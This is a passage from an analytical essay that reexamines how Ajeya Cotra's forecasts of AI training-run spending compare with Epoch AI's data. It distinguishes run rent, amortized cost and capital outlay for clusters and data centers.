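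Cotra's willingness to spend is the rent for one run, which depends on both the number of chips and the length of the run. The budget therefore already includes run length, and a separate term would count it twice. The comparable actual rate is the growth in chip-hours, which at a constant price is 1.69 × 1.53, or about 2.6 times a year. Cottier and colleagues' direct estimates are close to that, at 2.5 using rental prices and 2.4 using amortized cost.

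Spending that grows 1.41 times a year, as Cotra assumed, is 5.7 times higher after five years. At 1.7 times a year it is 14 times higher, and at 2.5 times a year it is 98 times higher. Cotra's assumption is therefore too low by a factor of 17 after five years when compared with the right rate, 2.5 times a year, but only by a factor of 2.5 when compared with the wrong one, 1.7 times a year.

A second problem with the comparison, which works in Cotra's favor, is that the 1.4 describes Cotra's path after 2025, while Epoch AI's data describe the years before. For those earlier years, Cotra projected growth of about 4 times a year from $1 million. Actual growth was about 3 times a year, from the $4.6 million often quoted for GPT-3 in 2020 to $1.05 billion for Grok 4 in 2025. Cotra's starting figure was too low and the projected growth was too fast, but these errors roughly offset each other, so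 the projection for 2025 was near the actual figure.

Alexander's verdict that Cotra was close on spending is right for the level in 2025, but the growth rates in the table don't support it. Cotra's growth rate for later years looks much too low. If the rent for the largest run kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach about $67 billion in 2030, in 2020 dollars, while Cotra's path gives less than $6 billion.

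These points don't undermine the calculation that follows from Alexander's table, in which Davidson's model with updated inputs gives a date of 2030 for human-level AI instead of 2043. The model takes growth in computation as an input, and multiplying chips by time and speed is a sound way to measure computation, however the table's rows are labeled. The figure of 3.6 is, if anything, too low. Epoch AI doesn't have all three inputs for every model, which lowers the product of the separate trends, and its direct estimate of the growth in training compute is 4.2 times a year.

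The correction changes how much of Cotra's error comes from algorithms. Up to 2025, Cotra's main error was in algorithmic progress, as Alexander argues. If recent trends continued after 2025, Cotra's rate would be too low by a factor of 2.3 a year for algorithms and 1.8 a year for spending, so the two errors would be similar in size.

Recent trends may not continue, because runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the economic limit of about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once they stop getting longer, the rental and amortized cost of a run can grow only as fast as the cluster does, at around 1.7 to 2.5 times a year on past trends, unless chip prices or rents change. If developers compensated by adding chips faster, capital outlay would grow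 faster than before, while rental and amortized cost would keep growing at their previous rate.

### Comparisons that mix measures

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson "more or less predicted the giant data center buildout of the past few years". Cotra's $1 billion forecast was for the computation of a single run, and it implies little about how much the industry would build. Big cloud companies are spending nearly $700 billion on AI this year, almost 400 times Cotra's figure for 2026, so the forecast was far too low if it is judged against capital spending.

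A rough calculation shows how capital spending on that scale can be consistent with runs that cost about as much as Cotra expected:

- Spread over five years, $700 billion is $140 billion a year.
- Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and those of Google and Meta) together used probably less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Half would be $70 billion.
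- If 60% of that goes to R&D, as at Anthropic in 2025, and final runs take 10–23% of R&D compute, all final runs together cost $4–10 billion a year.
- Divided among five developers, that is $0.8–1.9 billion each, for all the models they release in a year.

These shares are approximate, but the steps account for a 100- to 1,000-fold gap even if no one misjudged the cost of a run.

Capital spending should be compared with a projection of capital spending, so a cluster's price has to be converted into rent before it is compared with Cotra's path. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate to a cluster with $200 billion of hardware in June 2030. Cotra's path gives about $7 billion, in 2025 dollars, for a run in 2030, so the cluster seems to exceed it 28-fold, which is nearly ten years of growth on that path. But at the invented run's ratio of hardware price to rent, 6.7, a $7 billion rent corresponds to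 a cluster worth about $47 billion. The extrapolated cluster exceeds that by a factor of a little over four, or about four years of growth. This conversion assumes a 100-day run. If runs last nine months by then, $7 billion of rent corresponds to a cluster worth only about $17 billion, and the gap widens to a factor of 11.

**A company's computing bill and the cost of one run.** News reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. The $3 billion covers everything the company counted as training, including experiments that prepare for a final run, so it isn't directly comparable with Cotra's projection for a single run. That projection is $250 million for 2024, or about $300 million in 2024 dollars, which is a tenth of OpenAI's training spending. Denain and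 Wu estimate that all of OpenAI's final runs in about the same period cost $480 million at rental prices. The largest run cost less than that total, and therefore less than 1.6 times Cotra's figure.

It is easy to make the same mistake with growth rates. Epoch AI's rates for computing expense, about 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI, are far above Cotra's 1.4, but they include the cost of serving customers. A comparable forecast would cover a company's total computing expense.

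Cottier's 2023 study extrapolated amortized cost up to Cotra's spending ceiling. That ceiling is based on megaprojects, which suggest a limit on capital outlay rather than on amortized cost.

Measuring spending by amortized cost makes the ceiling of $300 billion, or 1% of American GDP today, look further away than it is. Amortized cost, which was $490 million for Grok 4 and is growing 2.4 times a year, would reach that ceiling in late 2032. Colossus cost $7 billion, and at the growth rate Pilz and colleagues found, 1.9 times a year, the price of the leading cluster would reach $300 billion in early 2031. At the faster rate of 2.5 times a year, it would do so in 2029. If the building counts too, as it did for the megaprojects, the slower trend gives $290 billion in June 2030.

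Cotra's own projection of rental cost doesn't reach the ceiling until about 2042. Part of that delay comes from the slow growth Cotra assumed after 2025, and part comes from measuring cost by rental price. The like-for-like comparison is between hardware purchases and the ceiling, as in Epoch AI's study of a possible AI Manhattan Project.
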